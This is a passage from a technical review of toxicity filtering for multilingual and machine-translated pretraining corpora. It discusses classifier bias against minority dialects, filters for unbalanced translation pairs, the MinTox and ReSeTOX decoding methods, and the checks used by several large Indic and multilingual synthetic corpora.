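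*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why classifiers make similar mistakes. People often direct abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in comments labelled toxic. Annotators who don't know African American English may also label harmless sentences as toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the identity or dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

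Xu and colleagues tested methods for detoxifying an existing model, GPT-2, rather than for filtering a pretraining corpus. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. These numbers may not apply to corpus filtering, but the explanation does, because a filter trained on the same labels would make the same mistakes.

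In more recent web text, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One of the classifiers removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Other filters did not show the same pattern. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions of every group, and another word list removed a larger share of mentions of men from formerly colonised countries than of Western women. Their conclusion that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most is therefore too strong.

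Some of the difference also comes from text that many developers would want to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters deleted, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Among those from formerly colonised countries, women who worked as models were also overrepresented, which suggests the filters remove some ordinary text about women's appearance or work.

There is much less evidence for languages other than English. Dan and colleagues warn that multilingual filters may mistake idioms, reclaimed slurs and dialect features for toxicity, and may remove too much text in minority varieties, but they give no figures for how much text is wrongly removed.

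Abadji and colleagues made a change to OSCAR that had nothing to do with toxicity but shows how quickly a small language variety can lose text. Earlier versions identified the language of each line, while the new one assigned most documents to a single language. The collection of Alemannic, a group of German dialects, shrank from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes because documents with some Alemannic lines but more lines of standard German now counted as German. The researchers still found about 30 megabytes of apparently Alemannic lines in the German collection. If a toxicity filter had deleted the documents instead, its users could not have recovered them.

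### Labelling or rewriting text instead of deleting it

A filter can also delete only the flagged sentences and keep the rest of the document. In the hypothetical example, this would remove 1% of clean text, while deleting every document with a flag would remove 26%. However, missing sentences can make a document hard to follow. Abadji and colleagues had a similar concern and kept repeated lines in most of their corpus, because deleting them could spoil song lyrics or forum discussions.

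They preferred to label documents and let users decide what to remove. They labeled a page "adult" if its web address appeared on a list of about 3.7 million addresses that schools use to restrict internet access. This method doesn't depend on splitting the text into words, so it works equally well in any script. But it misses abuse on ordinary websites, and developers can apply it to translations only if they keep each source document's address.

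According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Llama 3 also detected toxic content without removing it, and used the information later in development. Labelling text instead of deleting it lets developers try several thresholds without losing the original. But it doesn't make the detector more accurate, so a user who deletes everything labelled toxic still loses the clean text that was flagged by mistake.

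Rewriting toxic sentences politely keeps more of a document than deleting them. Dan and colleagues list several datasets for training models to do this, including one with about a thousand sentence pairs in each of nine languages, such as Hindi and Amharic. But rewriting can change a text's meaning or style. When Trhlik and colleagues rewrote toxic English sentences, the model's bias fell surprisingly little.

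Welbl and colleagues argue that the loss of minority text may be avoidable, particularly if researchers can build less biased classifiers. Until then, labelling and rewriting can reduce the damage from false alarms, but neither helps with toxic text that the detector misses. Rewriting also requires a model that writes the language well, which is a serious obstacle in languages such as Wolof.

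## Does filtering a translator's training data or output reduce added toxicity?

Developers can reduce added toxicity by filtering the sentence pairs a translation system learns from, or by blocking toxic words while it translates. In the best results, these methods removed about 90% of the toxicity that word lists could detect, with little loss of translation quality. But both methods leave toxicity from the source text in place, and a system may replace a listed insult with an unlisted one.

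### Removing unbalanced sentence pairs

A translation system can learn to add insults from training pairs in which only one side contains an insult. To find these pairs, a program counts the listed toxic words on each side and removes the pair if

$$|t_{\text{source}} - t_{\text{target}}| > k$$

where each $t$ is the number of toxic items on that side and $k$ is the largest difference the developer accepts. Here are four invented pairs, with the translations given in English and both "bloody" and "idiot" on the list:

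| Source | Translation | Toxic items | Removed if $k$ = 0? | Removed if $k$ = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The referee was late | The idiot was late | 0 and 1 | Yes | No |
| The idiot was late | The referee was late | 1 and 0 | Yes | No |
| The idiot was late | The idiot was late | 1 and 1 | No | No |
| The referee was late | The bloody idiot was late | 0 and 2 | Yes | Yes |

With $k$ = 0, the rule also removes the pair whose translation omits the insult, because it ignores which side has more toxic items. This makes sense if the developer uses the same pairs to train a system in both directions. It also matters for back-translation, where the machine-made sentence serves as the source. If a Samoan web page contains an insult and the machine's English version omits it, an English-to-Samoan system can learn from that pair to add insults when translating polite English.

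The NLLB team proposed removing only training pairs that differ by several toxic items, because its word lists were more precise when at least two items matched.

To test this, they trained systems to translate between English and five other languages, with and without filtering. They then counted toxic items in translations of FLORES-200 sentences. These are the results for translation out of English, with quality measured by chrF++, a variant of chrF:

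| Output language | Training pairs, before and after (millions) | chrF++, before and after | Toxic items, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoan | 7.3 / 3.8 | 48.7 / 49.4 | 33 / 22 |
| Southern Sotho | 10.2 / 6.2 | 44.4 / 44.4 | 9 / 6 |
| Twi | 7.1 / 2.9 | 35.7 / 36.7 | 138 / 136 |
| Umbundu | 1.2 / 0.8 | 13.1 / 23.3 | 1 / 0 |
| Venetian | 8.1 / 3.8 | 37.7 / 40.6 | 14 / 22 |

Total added toxicity fell only from 195 to 186. It rose in Venetian and hardly changed in Twi, which accounted for most of the total. In translation into English, the total fell from 13 to 11.

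Even these small changes may have little to do with real toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that native speakers checked the 37 flagged FLORES-200 translations from a larger NLLB system in eight other languages and confirmed only 5 as toxic.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the toxicity filter. The NLLB team apparently used their whole filtering process, which also removed duplicates, pairs whose two sentences differed greatly in length, and text in the wrong language. The whole process removed between 33% and 59% of the pairs in the table, far more than a toxicity filter alone would be likely to, so the other filters probably account for most of the improvement in quality.

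### Four versions of the training data

In their 2022 study of added toxicity, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small systems to translate from English into each of eight languages, varying only the toxicity filter. For each language, they used four versions of the training data: one unfiltered, two without unbalanced pairs (with $k$ = 1 or $k$ = 0), and one without any pair that had a toxic item on either side.

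The table gives the number of toxic outputs that ETOX detected for each version, then the four chrF scores on FLORES-200 in the same order. The toxicity counts are too high to come from FLORES-200, so they presumably come from HolisticBias, the collection of sentences about people that the rest of the study uses.

| Output language | Unfiltered | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 0 | No toxic items | chrF scores |
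|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 | 50.7, 50.6, 50.2, 50.4 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 | 62.5, 62.4, 62.4, 62.5 |
| Chinese, simplified | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 17.4, 16.7, 17.1, 17.1 |
| Chinese, traditional | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 10.9, 11.3, 11.1, 11.3 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 | 46.4, 63.2, 62.9, 63.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 | 47.4, 47.6, 47.0, 47.4 |
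| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 | 50.1, 49.3, 50.0, 49.9 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 | 48.2, 48.2, 48.3, 48.2 |

Removing every unbalanced pair reduced the total by 89%, from 17,080 to 1,853. The reduction was at least 81% in every language. Translation quality changed by no more than half a point in every language except French.

The unfiltered French system translated much worse than the filtered ones, scoring 46.4 chrF against about 63. Removing unbalanced pairs is unlikely to improve translation that much, so something probably went wrong when the researchers trained or tested the unfiltered system. The same fault may have affected its toxicity count. Comparing the two French systems trained with $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 0 is safer, and the count still falls by 84% between them.

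The milder filter, with $k$ = 1, reduced the total by only 18%, and the counts rose in Basque, traditional Chinese and Western Persian. The reduction was probably small because most unbalanced pairs differ by a single toxic item, which this filter ignores. The increases could be due to chance, since a single mistranslated description can add hundreds of flags in HolisticBias. The much larger reductions with $k$ = 0 are unlikely to be due to chance, because they appear in all eight languages.

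Removing all toxic pairs brought the total down a little further, to 1,304, but the French count was higher than with $k$ = 0. The system wrote listed French words over a thousand times even though its training data contained none, possibly because translation systems build words from fragments and can assemble a word they have never seen. Costa-jussà and colleagues included this strict filter only for reference, since a system trained this way may be unable to translate toxic language correctly.

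A more serious problem is that the researchers used the same word lists to filter the training data and to count toxic translations. If a system learned to use an unlisted insult instead of a listed one, it would appear to have improved. The filter may also have removed good training pairs because they contained harmless words on the lists, and a system that stopped using those words would also get a lower toxicity count.

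The 89% is therefore a reduction in listed words. The reduction in real toxicity may be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero. Many unbalanced pairs are mismatched, such as a film subtitle paired with the wrong line, and removing them also removes any unlisted insults they contain.

### Barring toxic words during translation

After filtering the training data, developers must retrain the system, which is slow and expensive. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) proposes MinTox, a method that works with an existing system.

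The system translates a sentence, and ETOX checks the result. If ETOX finds a toxic word in the translation but none in the source, the system translates the sentence again with that word barred. Both times, it builds several candidate translations in parallel, five in these experiments, and keeps the most probable. During the second attempt, it discards any candidate that contains the barred word. In one example, the system translated "plump father" into Catalan as "stupid father". With the word for "stupid" barred, it correctly translated "plump" as *robust*.

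MinTox removed between about 25% and 95% of detected added toxicity. For text output, which is what matters for a pretraining corpus, it removed between 83% and 94%. The low figures come from translation into speech. MinTox bars words in an intermediate text, and toxic words can reappear when the system turns that text into speech or when another program transcribes the speech for checking.

These figures depend on ETOX, but the researchers also checked some translations by hand. Native speakers read the new versions of the Spanish and Catalan translations of spoken English in which ETOX had found added toxicity. The number of toxic translations fell by about 90% in both languages, from 826 to 76 in Spanish and from 231 to 22 in Catalan, so the improvement was not just an artifact of ETOX's word lists. The 76 Spanish translations include 17 with insults that ETOX missed. But the native speakers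 were members of the research team, and they checked only translations that ETOX had originally flagged.

Of the 21 Catalan cases that ETOX still flagged, 18 contained *porqueria* ("filth"). The program had barred the word only when it was split as *por-quer-ia*, so the system could still produce it as *por-qu-eria*. Barring every possible division of the word should fix this.

Other failures are harder to fix, because barring a bad translation doesn't ensure that the system produces a good one. In Catalan, "hearing-impaired girl" was first translated as an obscene phrase and, once that was barred, as something like "girl of the herring". "Hunky grandma" changed from "idiot grandma" to *àvia burra*, which uses the word for a female donkey as an insult. In a Russian example, the system wrote the same insult with a different grammatical ending that was missing from the list. A later search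 with the same list would no longer find these last two insults.

The researchers also tried barring the whole word list during the second attempt, not just the word they had found. For English speech translated into text in other languages, this reduced the share of flagged translations from 0.176% to 0.080%. But it also lowered BLEU from 24.92 to 23.89 and took more computing, so they kept the simpler version.

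### Adjusting attention instead

*ReSeTOX* describes a method that doesn't bar words outright. It changes the system's attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. While the system is writing, a detector checks the unfinished translation. If the detector finds toxicity, the program makes one small adjustment to the attention values and scores the possible next words again. It chooses the adjustment to reduce

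$$L = \alpha L_m + (1-\alpha)L_f$$

where $L_m$ measures how likely the system is to continue with toxic words and $L_f$ measures how far its probabilities have moved from the original ones. Reducing $L_m$ alone could produce a polite sentence with the wrong meaning. The researchers therefore gave faithfulness to the original, $L_f$, a weight of 0.8.

They tested the method on HolisticBias translations to which an NLLB system with 600 million parameters had added toxicity. On average, it removed 57% of that added toxicity across 164 languages.

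Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled comments, was also available for six widely spoken languages. When ETOX guided the translation, toxicity fell by 65.8% as measured by ETOX and 58.9% as measured by Detoxify. When Detoxify guided it, the reductions were 73.9% and 70.6%. The similar results suggest that using the same detector to guide the translation and measure its toxicity did not greatly exaggerate the benefit. But both detectors are sensitive to rude words, so neither would test well for politely worded abuse.

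The method worked better on hallucinations than on mistranslations, particularly in low-resource languages. This is probably because changing the attention values can make the system rely more on the source, which doesn't help if the system has learned the wrong translation of a word. The correct translation was also usually missing from the system's alternatives, so the method often substituted another wrong word or left the word out. The researchers suggest that filtering unbalanced training pairs is more effective against mistranslations.

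### What the two methods cost

The MinTox study compared both methods on the same 600-million-parameter NLLB system:

| Method | FLORES-200, flagged | FLORES-200, BLEU | HolisticBias, flagged | HolisticBias, estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592% | 17.96 | 0.407% | 3.99 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 16.59 | 0.232% | 3.33 |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 17.29 | 0.030% | 3.73 |

An automatic scoring program estimated translation quality on HolisticBias, which had no human translations for comparison. MinTox removed more toxicity than ReSeTOX and reduced quality less on both datasets. However, based on a selection of examples, Costa-jussà and colleagues judged that ReSeTOX was slightly more likely to find the correct translation and MinTox was more likely to produce nonsense.

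The BLEU scores probably make both methods look worse than they are. Only about 0.6% of the FLORES-200 translations were initially flagged, and changing just those could hardly lower BLEU by 0.67 points, let alone 1.37. Different software or settings may explain some of the loss. *ReSeTOX* itself reports that its method preserved 99.5% of the BLEU score on average, although quality fell significantly on two measures in 37 languages.

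Most flags in FLORES-200 are false alarms, so the 94% reduction there mainly shows that MinTox can remove listed words, whether or not they are offensive. A false alarm can spoil a correct translation. In one ReSeTOX example, a French sentence about *Homo erectus* lost the explanation that the name means "upright man", probably because "homo" is on the French list of toxic words.

Neither method needs much extra computing. MinTox checks every translation against a word list, which takes little computing, and retranslates only the few sentences with added toxicity. If 0.4% of a billion sentences had added toxicity, it would have to retranslate four million. ReSeTOX needs more computing because it runs a detector at each step and must calculate any adjustment to the attention values. Its developers still expect translation to take only slightly longer, since most text triggers no adjustment.

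Deleting toxic words from the translation would take less computation, but it leaves broken sentences such as "Hello, I'm a grandfather without". For Spanish, *ReSeTOX* reports a perplexity of 147 for the original translations, 259 after adjusting attention and 660 after deleting the words. If a developer also filters for fluency, as Doshi and colleagues did, the filter may therefore discard some of the repaired text.

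### What Seamless and Omnilingual MT did

Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Seamless*, used an imbalance filter on the training data for SeamlessM4T v2, Meta's later system for translating speech and text in nearly 100 languages. They removed pairs if the number of toxic items on the two sides differed by more than one, using transcripts to count toxic words in speech. The mild filter in the 2022 comparison used the same limit and reduced toxicity by only 18%.

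After all the filtering, this training data had 304,000 hours of speech paired with translated text, and an NLLB system had produced the translations for about 237,000 of those hours. Developers can therefore use an imbalance filter on a large amount of machine-translated text, provided they still have the source.

Barrault and colleagues combined the training filter with a system for detecting and reducing added toxicity in translations, which is sensible because a mild training filter leaves many unbalanced pairs in the data. But a low toxicity rate in the combined system would not show how much each part contributed.

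Omnilingual MT, Meta's 2026 system for 1,600 languages, also learned partly from back-translated web text. Alastruey and colleagues describe several filters for this data, but none for toxicity. They excluded some web pages by URL, then removed sentences that were too short, too long or hard to identify by language. After translation, they compared the sentence embeddings of the source and the translation and removed pairs whose meanings seemed too different. They also looked for signs of repetition or untranslated text. These steps reduced the data from about 400 million sentences to 230 million.

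Comparing the meanings of a source sentence and its translation should remove many hallucinations, including toxic ones. But an accurate translation of an abusive web page would pass, and one wrongly chosen insult in a long sentence might not change the embedding enough for the translation to be removed. Unlike Omnilingual MT's developers, the NLLB team filtered toxic text from their back-translated data. OmniTOX later flagged few of Omnilingual MT's translations, so the lack of a toxicity filter may have done little harm, although the test sentences were unlikely to result in insulting translations.

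### Using a filtered system to build a pretraining corpus

A developer who uses a filtered translation system to build a pretraining corpus should expect less added toxicity, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. If the 89% reduction in the 2022 comparison applied to ordinary text, the roughly 600,000 sentences per billion with added toxicity would fall to about 65,000. However, that result came from small systems, and both it and the 57% average for ReSeTOX came from translating artificial sentences about people. MinTox removed 94% of the flags in formal text, but most of those flags were probably false alarms. Web pages contain a much wider range of words that a system could mistranslate.

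The filters also don't remove toxicity that was already in the source document. MinTox doesn't act if ETOX finds a toxic word in the source, even if the translation contains more toxic words. Removing unbalanced training pairs may even preserve more of the source's toxicity, because the system no longer learns from translations that left insults out. Preserving toxicity is desirable in a translation service but not in a pretraining corpus, so filtering the source documents still matters.

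Which methods a developer can use depends on the translation system. Filtering the training pairs requires the training data, which is rarely available for a general language model. Barring words requires control over how the model chooses its output, which a commercial service may not allow. A developer who saves computing by considering only one version of each translation, as Wang and colleagues did, can still bar words, but ReSeTOX would probably help less because it works by choosing among alternatives.

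Unlike a translation service, a corpus developer can leave a sentence out. The developer can also apply the imbalance rule to finished translations, without any retraining, and delete each sentence whose translation contains more listed words than the source. At the rates in the NLLB tests, this would remove about half a per cent of sentences, many of them false alarms. For a language with plenty of text, deletion is probably better than retranslation, which may produce nonsense or an insult that the list can't detect. Deletion leaves a gap in the document, though, so a developer with little text might prefer to retranslate the sentence and have a person check a sample of the results.

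All these methods depend on word lists when they are used in hundreds of languages. The 164 languages in the ReSeTOX and MinTox text experiments don't include Hindi or Gujarati, so the results are weak evidence of how well either method would have worked on Doshi and colleagues' corpus.

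## What do the builders of large synthetic corpora filter?

Developers of recent synthetic corpora mostly check that their text is in the right language, reads fluently and matches its source. Some also look for adult or toxic content, but they don't report how much remains after filtering.

Filtering practice varies widely across four large corpora. BhashaKritika, from the Indian company Krutrim, has 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. Nemotron-Pretraining-Indic-v1, from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, has 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. MultiSynt/MT, which Idahl and colleagues translated from English web pages into 36 languages, has about 4.8 trillion tokens. FineTranslations, which Hugging Face released in January 2026, contains translations from more than 500 languages into English and has over a trillion tokens.

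### Checks on the source text

Idahl and colleagues started from Nemotron-CC, an English web collection. They took a random sample of the natural pages that a set of quality classifiers had scored highest, without selecting further by topic or length. They report no toxicity check. The quality scores favour factual prose and formal language, which probably keeps out some abuse. But Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on quality-filtered text wrote more toxic text, so a quality score is a poor substitute for a toxicity check.

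NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used a later version of the same collection. According to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, about 40% of the planned sample consisted of questions and answers that a model had written from web pages. Much of the corpus is therefore model-written text that was then machine-translated, so a toxic sentence could come from a web page, the model that wrote the English or the model that translated it. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report no toxicity filter of their own for the English text, although the compilers of the collection may have removed some toxic pages earlier.

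*BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a synthetic corpus produced in several ways. About 70% of the tokens come from models that read an English web page and then wrote a new document in an Indian language. The rest come from Indian-language web pages, personas, mathematics problems, retrieved pages on Indian topics, and translations of Cosmopedia, a model-written English collection. The researchers used classifiers to rate the English source documents for educational value and sort them by subject, but the paper doesn't describe a toxicity check at this stage.

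Such a check would help less here than in a translated corpus. The English sources averaged 150 words and the new documents 414, so the models must have added much of the content. They also wrote in many styles, including textbooks, children's stories and Reddit posts. Rude language suits a Reddit post more than a textbook, but Manoj and colleagues report adult-word rates by language, not by style.

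InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* lists "early classification of toxic or spam-like content" among the dataset's safeguards against common translation problems. The purpose may have been partly practical, because a language model can refuse to translate abuse or get stuck repeating spam. InfoQ doesn't report what share of the text Hugging Face classified as toxic or what it did with that text.

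The check matters because the source is ordinary web text. Hugging Face took it from FineWeb2 and left out languages in which at least half of the material came from the Bible or Wikipedia. This made the collection less repetitive, but it also removed some of the text least likely to contain insults. Gemma 3 then translated the rest into English. Recognising toxic text in over 500 languages is difficult, so the classification probably worked unevenly, whichever program did it.

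Anyone can recheck the English side with a good English toxicity detector. But Hugging Face intends the dataset mainly for training systems that translate from English into other languages, and those systems learn to write the original text, not the English. The dataset keeps each original next to its translation, so a developer can at least look for toxicity imbalances between the two before training.

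### Filters on the finished text

Manoj and colleagues describe the most varied set of filters for finished text. They first check that each document is in the intended language, because a model asked for one language sometimes writes in another. For example, a news article about the government of Telangana, where many people speak Telugu, led a model to write in Telugu instead of Gujarati.

Rules then remove documents that have fewer than 100 words, have more than 2,500, or repeat too many six-word sequences. Another rule removes any document that contains a word from a list of adult terms. Manoj and colleagues call this material "NSFW" ("not safe for work") and also describe the result as a measure of toxic content. They compiled the list by hand and acknowledge that it is incomplete and includes some words that are harmless in certain contexts.

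The fluency filter uses perplexity, like the one Doshi and colleagues used, but with a simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it. Manoj and colleagues trained the model on 14.5 million samples of text, including Wikipedia, web pages and some synthetic text. They set the perplexity limit for each language so that 80% of a set of good documents would pass, then raised it where it still flagged too much good text. The limits range from 520 in Punjabi to 84,400 in Malayalam. The model counts whole words, and Malayalam builds long words out of many parts, so Malayalam text will often contain words that weren't in the training data.

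A final classifier labels each document as high or low quality. Manoj and colleagues trained it on about 384,000 examples that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model had labelled for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar. These are the percentages of documents that some of the filters flagged:

| Language | Wrong language | Repetition | Adult words | High perplexity | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
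| Bengali | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.75 | 11.10 | 0.21 |
| Gujarati | 11.20 | 18.93 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 23.96 |
| Hindi | 14.83 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 3.86 | 0.62 |
| Malayalam | 2.28 | 8.81 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 45.40 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.51 |
| Punjabi | 8.23 | 6.73 | 5.32 | 0.69 | 21.04 |
| Tamil | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 15.10 | 12.04 |
| Telugu | 4.18 | 2.08 | 0.57 | 1.45 | 25.22 |
| Overall | 7.66 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 7.09 | 3.40 |

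The adult-word filter flagged 24 times as many documents in Punjabi as in Malayalam. Punjabi documents were longer on average (545 words against 334), so a listed word had more chances to appear, but length can explain only a small part of the difference. The Punjabi list may contain more words with innocent meanings, or the Malayalam list may miss more adult content. The models may also have written more adult content in Punjabi. A Punjabi speaker could probably settle this by reading a few hundred of the flagged documents.

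The quality classifier labelled 98.9% of its test examples correctly, but all the test examples in Malayalam, Punjabi, Telugu and Kannada were of low quality. A classifier that rejected every document in those languages would have scored perfectly on them, so the test can't show whether the high rejection rates in the table are justified. The labels also don't cover toxicity, and a clear, grammatical and informative document can still be hateful.

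### Why a discard rate does not measure toxicity

After all the filters, Manoj and colleagues report discarding between 1.45% and 4.80% of the text, depending on how they made it:

| Method | Tokens generated (billions) | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| From Indian-language documents | 63.75 | 1.45% |
| From personas | 37.83 | 1.56% |
| From retrieved pages on Indian topics | 0.13 | 3.14% |
| From English documents | 394.85 | 3.36% |
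| Translation of Cosmopedia | 57.69 | 4.10% |
| From mathematics problems | 5.09 | 4.80% |

Mathematics lessons had the highest of these rates, probably because they broke the rules on length or language more often, not because they were more toxic.

A small trial with personas had a similar result. The filters rejected 1.93% of documents based only on an English persona, 3.50% when the researchers added a web page that suited the persona, and 14.43% when they added a random page. Manoj and colleagues attribute the increase to inconsistent language and lower quality, which is plausible when a model has to connect a persona, such as a young software engineer, with an unrelated article.

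The share of documents with adult words is more relevant, but it describes what the filter found and not what it missed. Suppose the filter flags a share $f$ of all documents, with precision $p$ and recall $r$. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the toxic documents that remain, as a share of the original corpus, are

$$m = f \cdot p \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}$$

ETOX averaged a precision of 17% and a recall of 35% on speech transcripts. With those values and $f$ at 1.13%, about 0.36% of the documents would be toxic and still in the corpus. With the same precision and a recall of 90%, the figure would be 0.02%. Manoj and colleagues don't report precision or recall for their list, so there is little evidence for their statement that toxic content is "generally well-controlled" except the low rate of flags.

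The researchers may not have deleted every flagged document. The language filter alone flagged 7.66% of documents overall, and the perplexity filter flagged 7.09%, but no method of producing text had a discard rate above 4.80%. If all the figures described the same documents and every flagged document was deleted, the overall discard rate would be at least 7.66%. The filter-by-filter figures may come from a different sample, or the researchers may have applied some filters more leniently in the end.

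### Testing for stereotypes

Manoj and colleagues also tested their Hindi text for social bias with the Word Embedding Association Test. They trained a program to give each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. They then compared two groups of words, such as those associated with Hindus and with Muslims, to see which was closer to positive words and which to negative ones.

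For a target word $w$, a set of positive words $A$ and a set of negative words $B$, the test calculates

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

where cos is the similarity of two words' numbers, from −1 to 1. The effect size compares the averages of $s$ for the two target groups, $X$ and $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $s$ across all the target words. Suppose the words in one group are on average 0.15 closer to positive words than to negative ones, while the words in the other group are equally close to both. If the standard deviation is 0.12, the effect size is 0.15/0.12, or 1.25. An effect size of zero would mean no difference between the groups.

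The effect sizes for religious bias were 1.30 in textbooks, 1.39 in blog posts and 1.73 in how-to guides, which Manoj and colleagues interpret as strong stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims. Gender bias was highest in stories, at 1.58, and caste bias ranged from 0.56 to 1.09. These values are high even though the other filters rejected little of the text, so apparently respectable text can carry a lot of prejudice.

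Some of the prejudice came from the web. The effect size for religion was 1.43 in the web pages used as sources for Hindi textbook-style documents and 1.14 in the documents themselves, so the models seem to have weakened the stereotype without removing it.

The researchers also replaced some biased passages with new ones that reversed the stereotype, which lowered the effect size from 1.34 to 1.29. This is weak evidence that the method works. Their measurements of religious bias in Hindi textbook-style text range from 1.14 to 1.34, so a change of 0.05 could easily be due to the choice of sample.

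A corpus could get a perfect score on this test and still be toxic. For example, one that insulted Hindus and Muslims equally often could have an effect size of zero. The researchers had a model write replacement passages that associated Muslims with positive qualities and Hindus with negative ones. This improves the balance, but such a passage could offend Hindu readers. The test also measures average word use across a million samples, so it can't identify individual abusive documents.

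### When a model judges its own translations

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used a language model to check translations. For the 12 Indian languages with the most text, including Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil and Urdu, they used Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. It translated each document in one piece, up to about 4,000 tokens, which kept the context that the sentence-by-sentence pipelines of Doshi et al. and Wang et al. lost.

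Gemma then compared its translation with the English, scored it from 0 to 100 for meaning, fluency, terminology, style and formatting, and listed the errors. Translations that scored at least 75 went into the corpus. Gemma used its list of errors to rewrite the rest and scored them again, and the developers discarded any that still scored below 75. The first translation passed for 93% of the English text in Hindi, but for only 57% in Kannada. After rewriting, about 95% of the English text for these languages had an accepted translation.

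NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report no toxicity or safety filter for the output. The judge should catch some added toxicity, because an insult that isn't in the English source changes the meaning. But under these rules a faithful translation of an abusive page deserves a high score, and leaving out the abuse should lower it. If the score falls below 75, the rewriting step may put the abuse back, since it is partly meant to restore missing content.

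A single insult added to a long document might also barely change the judge's score. In one trial, the developers changed the instructions to stop Gemma from altering digits in formulas and web addresses. These errors fell from 1,012 to 607, but the average score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

The developers tested the judge on translations with deliberate errors, such as changed names, reversed meanings and missing information. It was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English words. The errors they list don't include added insults, which would be simple and useful to add to the test.

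Using the same model to translate and to judge creates a further problem, because a gap in the model's training can affect both steps. If Gemma hasn't learned that a word is offensive in Odia, it may use the word in a translation and then approve that translation. The developers acknowledge that the model may rate its own output too highly. They had people read some of the output, starting with 92 Hindi documents, but say that this human review is not yet comparable across languages.

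The builders checked their translated test questions much more thoroughly, using a similar process with different models and a stricter pass mark of 98. Native speakers read a sample of the questions that the automatic judge had accepted and found only 73.1% of them valid, ranging from 46.6% in Tamil to 95.9% in Nepali. Small errors matter more in a test question than in a training document, so the training corpus may not be this bad. But the result shows that native speakers may reject text that a model has scored highly.

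### Weaker checks in smaller languages

For the other ten languages in the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat corpus, such as Bodo, Santali and Sindhi, a specialised system called Indic Translate produced the translations. Gemma judged them against a separate pass mark for each language, but did not rewrite them. For long Santali documents, the developers translated overlapping sections and used Gemma to join them. They produced Manipuri in Bengali script and then converted it using a fixed character table, because the translations were less stable when the system wrote Manipuri's own script directly.

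Using a different model as the judge prevents a model from approving its own text, but Gemma seems to be weak in some of these languages. On a standard test of translation from English, it scored 19.5 in Bodo on the chrF++ scale, while IndicTrans2 scored 44.0. Gemma may read Bodo better than it writes it, but someone should confirm this before relying on it to judge Bodo insults. The developers have not yet established how well the scores Gemma assigns in these ten languages agree with those of native speakers.

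MultiSynt/MT has a similar gap between languages. Tower+, a translation model with 9 billion parameters, covered 16 of the 36 languages, and a 72-billion-parameter version covered five of those. The other 20, including Maltese, Irish and Icelandic, were translated only by systems with roughly 75 to 230 million parameters that work on short passages. Before choosing systems, Idahl and colleagues had one native speaker in each of seven languages rate the candidates' translations of ten documents, marking down hallucinations and added text. None of the seven was among the smallest languages, and the researchers say they used the ratings to choose systems, not to validate the corpus.

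A translation system's recurring errors matter most in languages with little other text. If a developer combined all the Maltese text in MultiSynt/MT and *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a collection of natural web text in almost 200 language-script combinations, over 99% of the resulting corpus would be machine-translated. If the translation system regularly turned some harmless word into an insult, there would be very little natural Maltese to counteract it.

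Sangraha, a 2024 corpus of 251 billion tokens in 22 Indian languages, relies more on choosing safe sources. According to NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, more than half of it is English Wikimedia text translated by IndicTrans2. Most of the rest is web text from human-verified sources, and a smaller part is unverified web text that passed a perplexity filter. Verifying websites is much less work than reading documents and doesn't require a toxicity detector in each language, but a respectable news site can still have abusive comments under its articles.

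Manoj and colleagues used some of Sangraha's text to train their fluency and quality filters, and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat mixed its web text with their translations in training experiments. Toxic text left in Sangraha can therefore end up in other models, or make another project's fluency filter more likely to pass abusive language.

### Tracing a bad document

MultiSynt/MT and the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat corpus include identifiers that link each translation to its English original. Readers can use these to check whether the source was toxic, and for other purposes. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat corpus also records which part of the source collection each original belongs to.

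If a reader finds an abusive document in Kannada, an auditor can check the English original. If the original is abusive too, the auditor can search for the same identifier in every other language and remove all the translations, including those in languages with no detector. If the original is clean, the auditor can search the rest of the Kannada text for the same translation error.

The identifier also makes it possible to find copies in another script. For the 12 larger languages, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat converted about a tenth of the translations into Latin letters, and a word list in the original script would miss these copies.

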